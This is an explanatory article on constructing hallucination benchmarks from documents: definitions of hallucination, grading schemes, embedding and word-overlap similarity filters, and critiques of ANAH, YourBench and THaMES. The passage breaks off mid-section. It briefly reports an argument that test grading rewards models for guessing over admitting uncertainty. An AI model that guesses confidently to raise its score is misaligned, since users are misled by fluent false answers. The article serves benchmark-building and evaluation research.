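# Building question sets from documents for hallucination benchmarks

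## What a document-grounded hallucination benchmark measures

A hallucination benchmark is a set of questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to generate text, and count how often its answers contain false or unsupported claims. False claims tend to be as fluent as true ones, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer is unlikely to spot them.

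People can write such questions by hand, as they did for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). One person wrote each question and a second person answered it independently. This is slow, so many builders now have a language model, called the generator, write the questions from documents. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions produced this way. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generates 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia for each run of its short-answer test.

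### What settles the truth

Researchers can disagree about whether a reply is a hallucination, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) show with an example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might not, because the reply is true.

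Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone claiming that a model hallucinated should first state what counts as true, how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Under their definition, an answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by those criteria. They do not count "unknown" claims as hallucinations, but benchmarks built from documents usually do. In this wider sense, a hallucination is content in a model's answer that contradicts the source used for grading or is not supported by it.

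No complete source exists for questions about the world at large. Liu and colleagues recommend using a bounded source with a fixed version, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and accept that the test then measures agreement with that source rather than absolute truth.

The generator writes the question from the reference document, and the grader checks a model's answer against the same document, either directly or through a gold answer, which the builder has recorded as correct. *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used encyclopedia articles for both steps. One article, on the Persian polymath Omar Khayyam, yielded a question about his notable contributions to mathematics. GPT-4 and then human annotators compared a model's answer with the article, sentence by sentence. The answer credited Khayyam with a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle", but the article gives the work's title as "On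 the division of a quadrant of a circle". The answer also credited him with helping to develop the decimal system, which the article did not support. The last sentence, a wish that the reply was helpful, contained no fact to check.

This arrangement sets the gold answer before any model responds, so the grader needs no expertise in Persian mathematics. But a mistake in the document becomes a mistake in the gold answer, and a model that answers correctly is then marked wrong. Wei and colleagues found two reputable websites with different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, so a question written from either site would penalize the other site's date. They required two people to agree on every answer and at least two websites to support it, a cross-check that a builder relying on one document doesn't have. They still estimated that about 3% of their questions had real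 faults, such as conflicting sources or ambiguous wording.

### Input, training data and world

A grader can check an answer against the text the user supplied, the text the model was trained on, or the world. The terms for these checks have changed over time. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) dealt largely with systems that summarize or translate an input, so it defined two kinds of hallucination by their relation to that input. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, as when the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the input neither supports nor contradicts. For example, a summary might add that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which may well be true even though the source doesn't mention it.

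Bang and colleagues redefined extrinsic hallucination because chatbots often receive no text beyond the question itself. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data. A factual error is a separate category, meaning a claim that conflicts with established sources about the world.

Their example is a question about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that Tokyo hosted them in 2021. Paris has held the Games since, so the answer is a factual error, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. An answer of Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, would be both an extrinsic hallucination and a factual error. If the user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to that document,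 the answer "Paris" is factually correct but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of summaries, reserves "extrinsic" for content that is both absent from the passage and untrue, and labels true additions "benign". With this definition, "extrinsic" has three meanings, so readers can learn little from a published rate of extrinsic hallucination unless the definition is given with it.

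### Closed-book and open-book testing

In a closed-book test the model answers from memory alone, while in an open-book test it can use the document or a search tool. The same question can be used in both, but the two tests measure different abilities. On Google's leaderboard, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory and 36.2% on long answers about supplied documents, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%.

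An open-book question tests a model's reading only if the model could not answer it without the document. *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, checks this by having a Claude model attempt each question below expert level without the source fact, then tagging the ones it gets right.

In closed-book testing, outsiders often can't tell whether a wrong answer is a hallucination or a factual error, because they can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues call a wrong answer an extrinsic hallucination if it conflicts with the training data, or if the model made it up when the training data didn't cover the question. A wrong answer that repeats the training data is only a factual error. Benchmark builders therefore choose documents that almost every developer trains on. Ji and colleagues took their ANAH articles from Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and the Encyclopedia Britannica to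 make sure that "the model saw the truth". Bang and colleagues likewise assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia.

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) goes further and assumes that a model should correctly answer any factual question that Wikipedia covered by the model's cutoff date, and that a wrong answer reveals a failure to retrieve knowledge the model "ostensibly possesses". That seems too strong, because a model can encounter a fact once in training and not retain it in a usable form. Bang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on questions from obscure Wikipedia pages, as one would expect if models retain rarely repeated facts poorly.

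Jackson and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving training data out of the definition. They grade answers against authoritative sources and accept that a model with an earlier cutoff may score lower, though fewer than 2% of their questions have answers that first became public in 2025.

SimpleQA and the benchmark by Bang and colleagues are similar in practice, although Bang and colleagues class SimpleQA as a test of factuality and their own as a test of hallucination. Both use short questions, allow no documents and compare the reply with a recorded answer. Wikipedia is also among the sources for roughly 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Much of the difference between the two tests is in what their builders assume the model has read.

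### Correct, incorrect and declined answers

Most closed-book benchmarks follow Wei and colleagues in grading answers as correct, incorrect or declined. A correct answer contains the full gold answer and contradicts no part of it. An incorrect answer contradicts the gold answer in any way, even with a hedge. For example, one of their questions asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the gold answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but tentatively adds that Virgil van Dijk also scored is incorrect. A declined answer, which they call "not attempted", neither gives the full gold answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know". A judge, meaning a language model that grades answers or screens questions, usually assigns the grades. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with their judge on two.

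Benchmarks draw the lines between grades differently. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a reply that offers only generic disclaimers counts as declined. Bang and colleagues treat a reply that disputes the question as an attempt and count answers that the judge cannot verify as hallucinations, reasoning that every question has an answer. Jackson and colleagues add a fourth grade, partially correct, for replies such as "25" when the gold answer is 24.8.

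Two basic measures follow from the three grades:

- Accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- Hallucination rate among attempted answers = incorrect answers / (correct + incorrect answers)

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly, and declines 20. Its accuracy is 50/100, or 50%, and its hallucination rate is 30 wrong answers out of 80 attempted, or 37.5%. If it instead guessed on the 20 questions it declined and got 4 right, its accuracy would rise to 54% and its hallucination rate to 46%.

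| | Declines 20 questions | Guesses on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / incorrect / declined | 50 / 30 / 20 | 54 / 46 / 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 54% |
| Hallucination rate among attempted answers | 37.5% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it | 60% | 100% |

The guesser scores higher on accuracy, although it made 16 more false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading is one reason hallucinations persist, because developers optimize models to do well on tests, and guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty on most tests.

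Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", shown in the last row of the table, but they define it differently. They divide incorrect answers by all answers that were not fully correct, which here gives 30/50. This measures how often the model makes something up when it fails to answer correctly. A model that never declines and earns no partial credit scores 100%, even if it answers most questions correctly.

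Accuracy and the hallucination rate among attempted answers need to be read together, because a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. In the HalluLens short-answer test, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate of 13 models, 26.84%, but it declined 56.77% of the questions and answered only 31.62% correctly. GPT-4o hallucinated in 45.15% of its attempts, declined 4.13% of the questions and answered 52.59% correctly. Which of these 2024 models is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues propose setting an explicit penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns 0, and an incorrect answer loses p points. At p = 1, the invented model averages 0.20 points per question when it declines and 0.08 when it guesses. At p = 9, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score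 above zero.

Results also depend on the instructions given to the model. Jackson and colleagues tell each model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. Their rates are not comparable with those from a test without such an instruction.

### Measuring how alike two questions are

All these percentages are calculated as if each question were an independent measurement, which may not be true. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that SimpleQA contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. A model that is weak on that subject is penalized for it 119 times. To find such clusters among thousands of questions, benchmark builders need a numerical score for how similar questions are.

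A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence. A neural network computes these lists so that sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) showed that this makes comparing sentences much faster. The earlier language model BERT had to read two sentences together to compare them, so comparing every pair among 10,000 sentences (49,995,000 pairs) took about 65 hours. Sentence-BERT reads each sentence once, which takes about 5 seconds for all 10,000, and comparing the embeddings then takes about a hundredth of a second.

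The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results), and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Let u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For u and w = (−4, 3), the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors are at a right angle. Doubling u to (6, 8) changes neither result, because the similarity depends only on direction. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

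Haas and colleagues chose a similarity cutoff of 0.77 for their embeddings, which reduced their set from 3,095 questions to 2,871. A high score indicates similar meaning, but not necessarily the same answer. For example, two of the Colombian questions ask when Motavita and Turbo were founded, and the gold answers are 1816 and 1840.

### What a question and a set need

A candidate question, one that has not yet passed any filter, needs five properties. It must be grounded, with its subject and anything it presupposes taken from the reference document. It must be distinct, with no other question in the set so similar that the second adds little new measurement. It must be answerable, fully and from the reference document alone. It must be objective, which means it asks for a fact and avoids opinion, live controversy and prediction. It must be difficult enough that capable models still get it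 wrong. The set as a whole must be diverse, varied enough in topic, question type and answer type that no single gap in a model's knowledge determines its score.

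## Generating candidate questions from a document

Many benchmark builders now follow a procedure that comes partly from ANAH, which Ji and colleagues built from encyclopedia articles in 2024. A language model writes ten questions about a document, then a series of filters removes those that are repetitive, unanswerable, subjective or easy. Ji and colleagues published their prompts, so anyone can trace each step.

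### Topics and documents

To find topics of public interest, Ji and colleagues used Google Ngram Viewer, which counts how often a phrase appears in scanned books, and favored the most frequent names. They also took topics from public lists, such as Wikipedia's timeline of Chinese history and a ranking of influential people. Each topic is a person, an event, a place or a thing.

The next task was to find the right encyclopedia article for each topic. One name can have several meanings, and different encyclopedias can give the same thing different names. If the topic is the planet Mercury, an article about the metal will produce questions about the wrong subject. The researchers first looked for an entry with exactly the same name. Where that failed, they ranked possible entries by the similarity of their embeddings, then showed a language model, InternLM, two entries at a time with their introductions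 and asked whether both referred to the same thing. People resolved the remaining naming problems by hand.

Choosing famous topics makes it likely that the tested models were trained on text about them, but it probably also makes the questions easier, as the HalluLens results on obscure pages suggest.

### The ten-question prompt

The prompt casts the model as a question generator and supplies a topic and its reference document. It sets four requirements for the ten questions:

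- The document alone must contain the full answer, and the question must be objective, not open-ended.
- The questions should vary in type (what, when, where, why) and cover all aspects of the document.
- They can range from general knowledge to specialist knowledge.
- Each item must contain only one question.

Most of what the filters later check is therefore already in the instructions. The filters exist because a generator doesn't reliably follow them.

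The prompt also doesn't instruct the generator to make each question self-contained, meaning understandable to a reader who has never seen the document. It doesn't request answers, so ANAH has no short gold answers, and annotators compare each reply with the document itself. Ji and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the questions.

The questions were newly written instead of borrowed from existing datasets, to reduce the chance that models had already trained on them. They were deliberately about facts the models should have seen in training.

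Asking for ten questions regardless of the document's length works poorly for short documents. A long article on Omar Khayyam easily supplies ten, but a generator working from a three-sentence entry has to repeat questions or ask about things the entry doesn't mention.

### Two similarity cutoffs on different scales

The first filter removes near-duplicates. Ji and colleagues computed an embedding for each question, using the small models MiniLM for English and CoSENT for Chinese. They treated two questions as too similar if their score exceeded 0.9 in English or 300 in Chinese. They chose both thresholds "by case study", which presumably means they looked at example pairs and picked values that seemed to separate near-duplicates from distinct questions. They do not state whether they compared questions only within a topic or across the whole set.

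The Chinese number can't be a cosine similarity, which never exceeds 1, and Ji and colleagues do not explain its scale. They may have used the dot product of the two embeddings without dividing by their lengths. The model's Hugging Face page, *text2vec-base-chinese*, lists a network that reads the sentence and a step that averages its output into 768 numbers, but no step that scales the result to length 1. Dot products of such embeddings could well be in the hundreds.

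If the filter applied its cutoff of 300 to raw dot products, the cutoff depends on the lengths of the embeddings as well as the meaning of the questions, because the dot product is the cosine multiplied by both lengths. For two embeddings of length 20, a dot product of 300 corresponds to a cosine of 300/400 = 0.75. For two of length 18, it corresponds to 300/324, or about 0.93. Two embeddings of length 17 can't reach 300, because 17 × 17 = 289, so the filter would keep both questions even if they were identical. Either way, another builder can't reuse the number 300 without knowing the scale it was measured on.

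### Screening with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

GPT-3.5 then runs two checks on the questions. In the objectivity check, the model receives a numbered list of questions without the document and answers yes or no for each on whether the question is objective, is about facts, is not open-ended, and has a definite answer. In the answerability check, the model receives one question and the reference document and answers yes or no on whether the document contains the answer.

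Neither prompt allows the judge to explain its answer. The checks therefore take little compute, but a builder who doubts a "yes" can't see which sentence the judge took to contain the answer.

The English answerability prompt is also inconsistent. GPT-3.5 is first told to judge whether the question is "fully answerable" from the document, then asked whether it is possible to answer it "at all". If the document covers only one part of a two-part question, the question fails under the first wording but arguably passes under the second. The Chinese version uses the word for "fully" both times, so the English and Chinese halves of ANAH may have been filtered with different strictness.

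In the final selection, GPT-4 picks the three best questions for each topic. The prompt gives four characteristics of a good question. Authenticity means that the question contains nothing false, ambiguous or deliberately misleading. Answerability, unlike in the GPT-3.5 check, means that the question is not too subjective, controversial or predictive. Difficulty means that the question should be somewhat hard "for the model". Diversity means that GPT-4 should discard similar questions and choose ones that differ in type, complexity and depth. GPT-4 replies with only the numbers of its three choices.

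The published prompt includes no instructions for weighing these characteristics against each other, for example when the hardest question is also the most ambiguous. It also has no placeholder for the reference document, so GPT-4 apparently had to rely on its own knowledge to recognize false information in a question.

GPT-4 also had to judge difficulty by reading, because no model had attempted the questions before it chose among them. A question with a technical term can look hard but be easy for a model that saw the article many times in training, while most models may wrongly answer a plain question about a date that looks easy.

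### What ANAH's results reveal about its filters

Ji and colleagues then collected two answers to each selected question, one from GPT-3.5, which was given the document, and one from an early version of InternLM-7B, which was not. GPT-4 and human annotators labeled the sentences of those answers.

| | English | Chinese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 476 | 324 | 800 |
| Annotated answers | 2,626 | 1,772 | 4,398 |
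| Annotated sentences | 6,606 | 5,582 | 12,188 |

If each question has two answers, the 4,398 answers correspond to about 2,200 questions, which matches the total that Ji and colleagues give. If the generator wrote ten candidates for each of the 800 topics, it produced about 8,000, of which a little over a quarter remained.

That survival rate is almost useless for judging the individual filters. GPT-4 kept three questions per topic, so the total could not exceed 2,400 however good the candidates were. A topic ended with three questions whether the earlier filters had removed one of its ten candidates or six. Ji and colleagues do not report how many questions each step rejected.

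Ji and colleagues did not test any of the question filters by removing it, which is called an ablation. To test the answerability check this way, they would have had to build the set again without it and have people count the unanswerable questions in the final set. The ablations in their paper are of a model trained on ANAH to find hallucinations in answers. One of them shows how much a judge depends on the document. On unfamiliar topics, their 7-billion-parameter annotator labeled 77.89% of sentences correctly with the reference document and 57.34% without it. People screened the topics and documents and corrected the labels on the answers, but Ji and colleagues describe no human review of the questions.

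The answers offer some indirect evidence of the questions' difficulty. In English, InternLM-7B hallucinated in 57% of its sentences without the document, while GPT-3.5 did so in about 9% with it. The selected questions were clearly hard for a weak model answering from memory. But nobody collected answers to the rejected questions, so it is unknown whether GPT-4 picked harder ones than a random draw would have.

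### The same prompt in ANAH-v2

In *ANAH-v2*, Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) reused the ten-question prompt word for word. Their main aim was to train a better hallucination annotator, and they enlarged the dataset in stages. First they collected answers to the existing questions from 13 more models. Then they raised the number of topics from 800 to 3,172, again choosing them by frequency in books, and generated new questions about each one. The final dataset has 196,930 answers and 822,520 labeled sentences.

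Gu and colleagues describe removing similar answers, but not removing similar questions or checking that the new questions are answerable and objective. Skipping these steps may do little harm when training an annotator, because it can learn to compare a sentence with a document even from a poor question.

Questions that the document can't answer are a bigger problem when the data serve as a benchmark, as Gu and colleagues intend theirs to. They report hallucination rates for 13 models that answered without the document, from 47.17% for DeepSeek-67B to 87.84% for InternLM2-7B. These rates include "unverifiable" sentences, which the document neither supports nor contradicts. If a question asks for something the document omits and a model answers correctly, the annotator finds no support for the answer and labels it a hallucination. Unanswerable questions can therefore raise every model's rate,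 especially for models that know more than the document contains.

### Passages instead of whole documents

In ANAH, the generator receives the reference document and writes all ten questions from it. YourBench and THaMES, two later tools that build questions from user-supplied documents, give the generator shorter passages. In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) say they do this because models overlook material in long inputs and perform worse as inputs grow.

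YourBench splits a document into passages by meaning and length. It computes an embedding for every sentence and adds sentences to the current passage one at a time. Once the passage exceeds a minimum length, YourBench ends it when the next sentence is too dissimilar from the previous one or would push the passage over a maximum length. With hypothetical limits of 100 and 300 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and a similarity cutoff of 0.5, a 180-token passage would end before a sentence with a similarity of 0.3 but absorb a short sentence with a similarity of 0.7. A 60-token passage would absorb either sentence because it is still below the minimum.

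To generate questions that combine facts from different parts of a document, YourBench joins several randomly chosen passages. These passages may be unrelated, so the generator may have to combine facts that have no interesting connection.

Liang, Arun and colleagues (2024), in *THaMES*, address a different problem, which is that random draws can return to some passages repeatedly and miss others. They give each passage i a weight based on a count c, apparently the number of times the tool has already used that passage:

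weight of passage i = 1 / (c + 1)

The chance of drawing a passage is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If the tool has used three passages 0, 1 and 3 times, their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and their chances of being drawn are 57%, 29% and 14%. A passage becomes less likely to be drawn each time it is used, but its chance never reaches zero.

Splitting has drawbacks of its own. A passage that begins "He resigned two years later" doesn't identify who resigned. YourBench therefore has a language model, DeepSeek-V3, summarize the whole document, usually in three to five sentences, and gives this summary to the generator with each passage. Shashidhar and colleagues write the generation step as a random draw:

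(question, answer, quotations) ~ p( · | prompt, S, c)

Here S is the summary, c is the passage, and p is the generator's probability distribution over possible outputs given these inputs. The prompt instructs the generator to draw questions only from the passage and to use the summary only as background, which limits the effect of any errors in the summary.

A summary can't supply every detail from the rest of the document. Suppose one passage reports that a museum moved in 1950 and another, ten pages later, reports a second move in 1971. "When did the museum move?" has one answer in the first passage but two in the document, so it will pass a check that uses only the first passage.

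### What later prompts add

YourBench prompts its generator to write more questions for passages rich in information, fewer for passages with little, and none for passages that contain only menus or advertising. The generator therefore does not have to fill a quota of ten.

Both tools also require self-contained questions, which suits closed-book tests. YourBench bans phrases such as "according to the document". Liang and colleagues instruct their generator, GPT-4o-mini, to state every name and title that a reader needs and to avoid pronouns without a clear referent. Each question must have a single answer, must not contain that answer, and must concern something that hasn't changed since the document appeared. They also ban phrases like "the context" in capital letters, probably because the generator kept using them. An example of the desired form names both the person and the school: "In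 what year did Jann Wenner complete secondary education at Chadwick School?"

THaMES then has the model rewrite many of these simple questions into more complicated ones. The new version may require an inference, combine several passages, describe a situation, include a distraction, or consist of two questions. The last type breaks ANAH's rule of one question per item, and it complicates grading because a reply can get one half right and the other wrong.

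YourBench allows more kinds of questions, including open-ended, counterfactual and false-premise ones, which a builder of a hallucination benchmark would have to remove. One published example asks how a man's actions during a robbery affected his community's sense of security. The human reviewers marked it valid, although two sensible readers of the news story could answer it differently.

The YourBench generator must also rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a 6 to a question about how a scholarship program would contact its applicants, even though a single sentence in the passage gives the answer (by email). One example is weak evidence, but it suggests caution about ratings that a model produces just by reading, as GPT-4 had to do for ANAH.

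### Several generators

A single generator tends to repeat the same kind of question. Shashidhar and colleagues recommend giving the same passages to models of different sizes from different developers and pooling the questions. They compared 26 models as generators on documents published after March 1, 2025. Using recent documents makes a model less likely to write questions from memory instead of from the passage. ANAH does the opposite and uses articles that were already in models' training data. Recent documents suit open-book tests better than closed-book ones.

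Twenty trained annotators reviewed 2,000 of the generated questions, with three judging each one. A question counted as valid if the majority found it clear, sensible and answerable from the supplied text. The annotators agreed fairly well, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, only about 85% of the questions were valid, even after automatic filtering.

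Of the generators tested, OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest validity, 96%, but scored only 0.26 for diversity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how widely the questions' embeddings spread out. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest diversity, 0.93, with 81% validity. Shashidhar and colleagues see a trade-off in which a generator that sticks to obvious facts makes fewer mistakes but covers less of the document. The trade-off isn't strict, since DeepSeek V3 reached 90% validity and 0.90 diversity. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the pattern is now more informative than the particular scores.

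About one question in seven fails, which is high for a benchmark. The rate for SimpleQA is roughly 3%, though under different criteria. Pooling generators also creates more repetition, because several models will generate questions about the most prominent fact in a passage. YourBench reduces this repetition afterwards by grouping similar questions and keeping one from each group.

### An invented passage and ten candidates

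A short example shows how these faults look in practice. The following passage describes a lighthouse that does not exist:

> Skarrow Lighthouse stands on the northern tip of the island of Tarn Venn. The engineer Ida Morrell designed it, and it opened in 1923 after four years of construction. It replaced a wooden beacon that a storm had destroyed in 1917. Morrell chose black basalt for the tower because the local sandstone crumbled in salt air. The lamp burned kerosene until 1958, when the harbor board installed an electric one. The last keeper, Tomas Reed, left in 1986. Some islanders say that Reed kept the lamp lit through the blizzard of 1963, but the board's log records two dark nights. The board plans to open the tower to visitors in 2031.

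A generator might produce these ten candidates:

| No. | Candidate question | Answer in the passage | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In what year did Skarrow Lighthouse open? | 1923 | Sound |
| 2 | When did Skarrow Lighthouse first open? | 1923 | Repeats no. 1 |
| 3 | In what year did Skarrow Lighthouse get an electric lamp? | 1958 | Sound, though worded much like no. 1 |
| 4 | Why did Ida Morrell choose basalt for Skarrow Lighthouse? | The local sandstone crumbled in salt air | Sound |
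| 5 | What fuel did the lamp burn before 1958? | Kerosene | Not self-contained |
| 6 | Who designed Skarrow Lighthouse, and how much did it cost? | Ida Morrell; no cost given | Only half answerable |
| 7 | Is Skarrow Lighthouse Ida Morrell's finest work? | None | Opinion |
| 8 | Did Tomas Reed keep the Skarrow lamp lit throughout the blizzard of 1963? | Two conflicting accounts | Disputed |
| 9 | When will Skarrow Lighthouse open to visitors? | A plan for 2031 | Prediction |
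| 10 | How many years after a storm destroyed the beacon at Skarrow did the lighthouse open? | Six | Sound, and requires two sentences |

ANAH's two GPT-3.5 checks would probably catch only some of these faults. The question about Morrell's finest work calls for an opinion, so the objectivity check should reject it. The question about the blizzard looks like an ordinary yes-or-no question of fact, and a judge given only the question can't detect that the accounts conflict.

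The answerability check can pass a question that doesn't name its subject, such as the one about the lamp's fuel. The judge has the passage, so it can identify the lamp and find the answer, kerosene. A model that later receives the question without the passage can't tell which lamp is meant. Closed-book questions therefore need a separate check in which the judge sees only the question and decides whether its subject is clear.

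### Quoted evidence

ANAH's answerability judge outputs yes or no without supporting evidence. YourBench instead requires the generator to write an answer with each question and quote the passage text that supports it. A program can then check whether the quotations appear in the passage. HalluLens and THaMES also record answers, but produce them in a separate step after the question.

It does this by fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences such as a changed comma. The program slides along the passage to find the stretch of text that best matches the quotation, and scores the match:

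match = 2 × M / (length of quotation + length of stretch)

M is the number of characters that the two have in common, in the same order. In one of their two versions of the formula, Shashidhar and colleagues consider only stretches at least as long as the quotation and multiply the result by 100, but their cutoff of 0.85 is on a scale from 0 to 1. A question's citation score is the average match across all its quotations, or 0 if it has none. YourBench keeps the question if the score is above 0.85. Shashidhar and colleagues say that this cutoff worked well in practice but give no results for others.

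The first candidate is about the year the lighthouse opened. If the generator quotes "it opened in 1923", all 17 characters match and the score is 2 × 17 / (17 + 17) = 1. If it miscopies the date as "it opened in 1932", the first 15 characters still match, and so does one of the last two, so M is 16 and the score is 2 × 16 / (17 + 17), or about 0.94. The quotation passes the filter even though its date, the only part that matters for the answer, is wrong. A longer quotation with the same mistake would score higher.

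Averaging can also let through a question with a largely invented quotation. If that quotation scores 0.6 and the question's two other quotations are exact, the average is about 0.87 and the question passes. A stricter builder could require every quotation to pass separately and every number in a quotation to match exactly.

A genuine quotation can also mislead. For the question about the blizzard, a generator could answer "yes" and quote "Reed kept the lamp lit through the blizzard of 1963". Those words appear verbatim in the passage, so they score 1. But the generator has cut the start of the sentence, which attributes the claim to some islanders, and the part at the end about the log contradicting them.

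Human reviewers of YourBench found similar failures in real output. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a question about how many children a woman had and gave the correct answer, four. As evidence it quoted a sentence about her positive outlook, which appears word for word in the article but doesn't mention children, although the sentence before it does. The reviewers marked the question invalid because of the quotation, even though the question and answer were usable. Faulty evidence may therefore have been the only problem with some of the 15% of questions that failed review.

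A more serious error came from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, working from a news story about a committee hearing on an Idaho daycare bill, at which a man described his infant nephew's death. The model generated a question about how the death had influenced the testimony, and an answer that described it as a pivotal moment that strengthened opposition to the bill. The quotation was a real sentence from the story, in which the man recounted how the child's mother learned of the death. Nothing in the story indicates that his account changed anyone's testimony, and the committee passed the bill five to four. The reviewers found the answer inaccurate and unsupported by the quotation. The citation score can't detect this kind of error because the program compares the quotation only with the passage, not with the question or answer.

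## Removing near-duplicate questions

A generator that writes questions passage by passage will produce some near-duplicates. In *Bringing legal knowledge to the public by constructing a legal question bank* (2025), GPT-3 wrote questions for each paragraph of web pages about the law, which could yield tens of questions for a long page. A small fraction were the same legal question in slightly different words. Human writers repeat themselves too; SimpleQA, for example, has 119 questions about Colombian municipalities.

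Before deleting any questions, a builder has to decide what counts as a duplicate. Two questions can be alike in at least five ways, and no single method detects every kind of similarity.

### Five kinds of sameness

Apart from the Colombian pair, the examples in this table come from the invented passage about Skarrow Lighthouse.

| Kind | Example pair | Word matching | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
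| Same wording | "In what year did Skarrow Lighthouse open?" twice, once without the question mark | Finds it | Find it |
| Same meaning in other words | "In what year did Skarrow Lighthouse open?" and "When did the Skarrow light enter service?" | Often misses it | Usually find it |
| Same fact from another side | "In what year did Skarrow Lighthouse open?" and "Which lighthouse on Tarn Venn opened in 1923?" | Unreliable | Unreliable |
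| Same template, another name | The founding years of Motavita and of Turbo | Finds it if the template contains rare words | Often find it |
| Same source page | "In what year did Skarrow Lighthouse open?" and "Why did Ida Morrell choose basalt for Skarrow Lighthouse?" | Misses it | Usually miss it |

Identical wording needs no similarity score. A program can strip out capitals and punctuation and compare the text directly.

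When two questions ask for different parts of the same fact, they share a name or a date, so both methods give them some similarity. But a similarity cutoff high enough to keep other questions about the lighthouse will probably miss the pair. One remedy is to attach each question's answer before comparing, so that both texts contain "opened", "Skarrow" and "1923". *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of image descriptions, similarly embeds each multiple-choice question together with its answer options.

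Whether to remove questions that share a template is a matter of judgment. Motavita and Turbo have different founding years, and a model can get one right and the other wrong, so neither question strictly repeats the other. Haas and colleagues still removed such questions because they wanted the set to cover diverse subjects. Huang and colleagues keep two similar questions if their correct answers differ. That rule suits a test of whether a description covers every detail of an image, but in SimpleQA it would keep questions about any two municipalities with different founding dates.

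To find questions from the same page, a builder has to compare web addresses or passage numbers instead of text. Keeping only one question per page worked for SimpleQA, whose writers drew on thousands of pages, but a builder who generates ten questions per article would lose nine of them under that rule.

### Matching words

TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", represents a question as a list of numbers with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. A common version calculates each entry as follows:

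weight of a word = (times it occurs in the question) × ln(N / number of questions that contain it)

N is the number of questions in the set. A word like "what" gets a weight near zero because it occurs in many questions, while a rare word gets a large weight. The program then compares two lists by their cosine, as it would compare embeddings.

SimpleQA has eight questions about the codes of India's Regional Transport Offices (RTOs). One is about the code for Androth in Lakshadweep, and another is about the code for Phek in Nagaland. Suppose a set of 2,871 questions contains "Regional", "Transport", "Office" and "RTO" only in these eight, and each place name only once. Each shared word then has a weight of about 6, and each place name about 8. If we ignore the other words, the dot product is 4 × 6² = 144, and each question's list of weights has a squared length of 144 + 2 × 8² = 272. The similarity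 is 144/272, or about 0.53, even though the two questions are about different places.

Jaccard similarity is simpler. For text, it is usually the number of distinct words that two questions share divided by the number that appear in either. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a filter that rejected questions with a Jaccard similarity above 0.55 for the same patient case and above 0.45 for different patients. Questions about the same patient share details of the case, which may be why their cutoff is higher.

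Word overlap can score two different questions as more similar than two versions of the same question. "In what year did Skarrow Lighthouse open?" and "When did Skarrow Lighthouse first open?" share 4 of their 9 distinct words, for a similarity of 0.44. The first question shares 6 of 11 with "In what year did Skarrow Lighthouse get an electric lamp?", for a similarity of about 0.55. A filter with a cutoff of 0.45 would therefore delete one of the two different questions and miss the real duplicate.

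### Names, numbers and negation

Embeddings are better at recognizing paraphrases, but they can fail when one word separates two questions with different answers.

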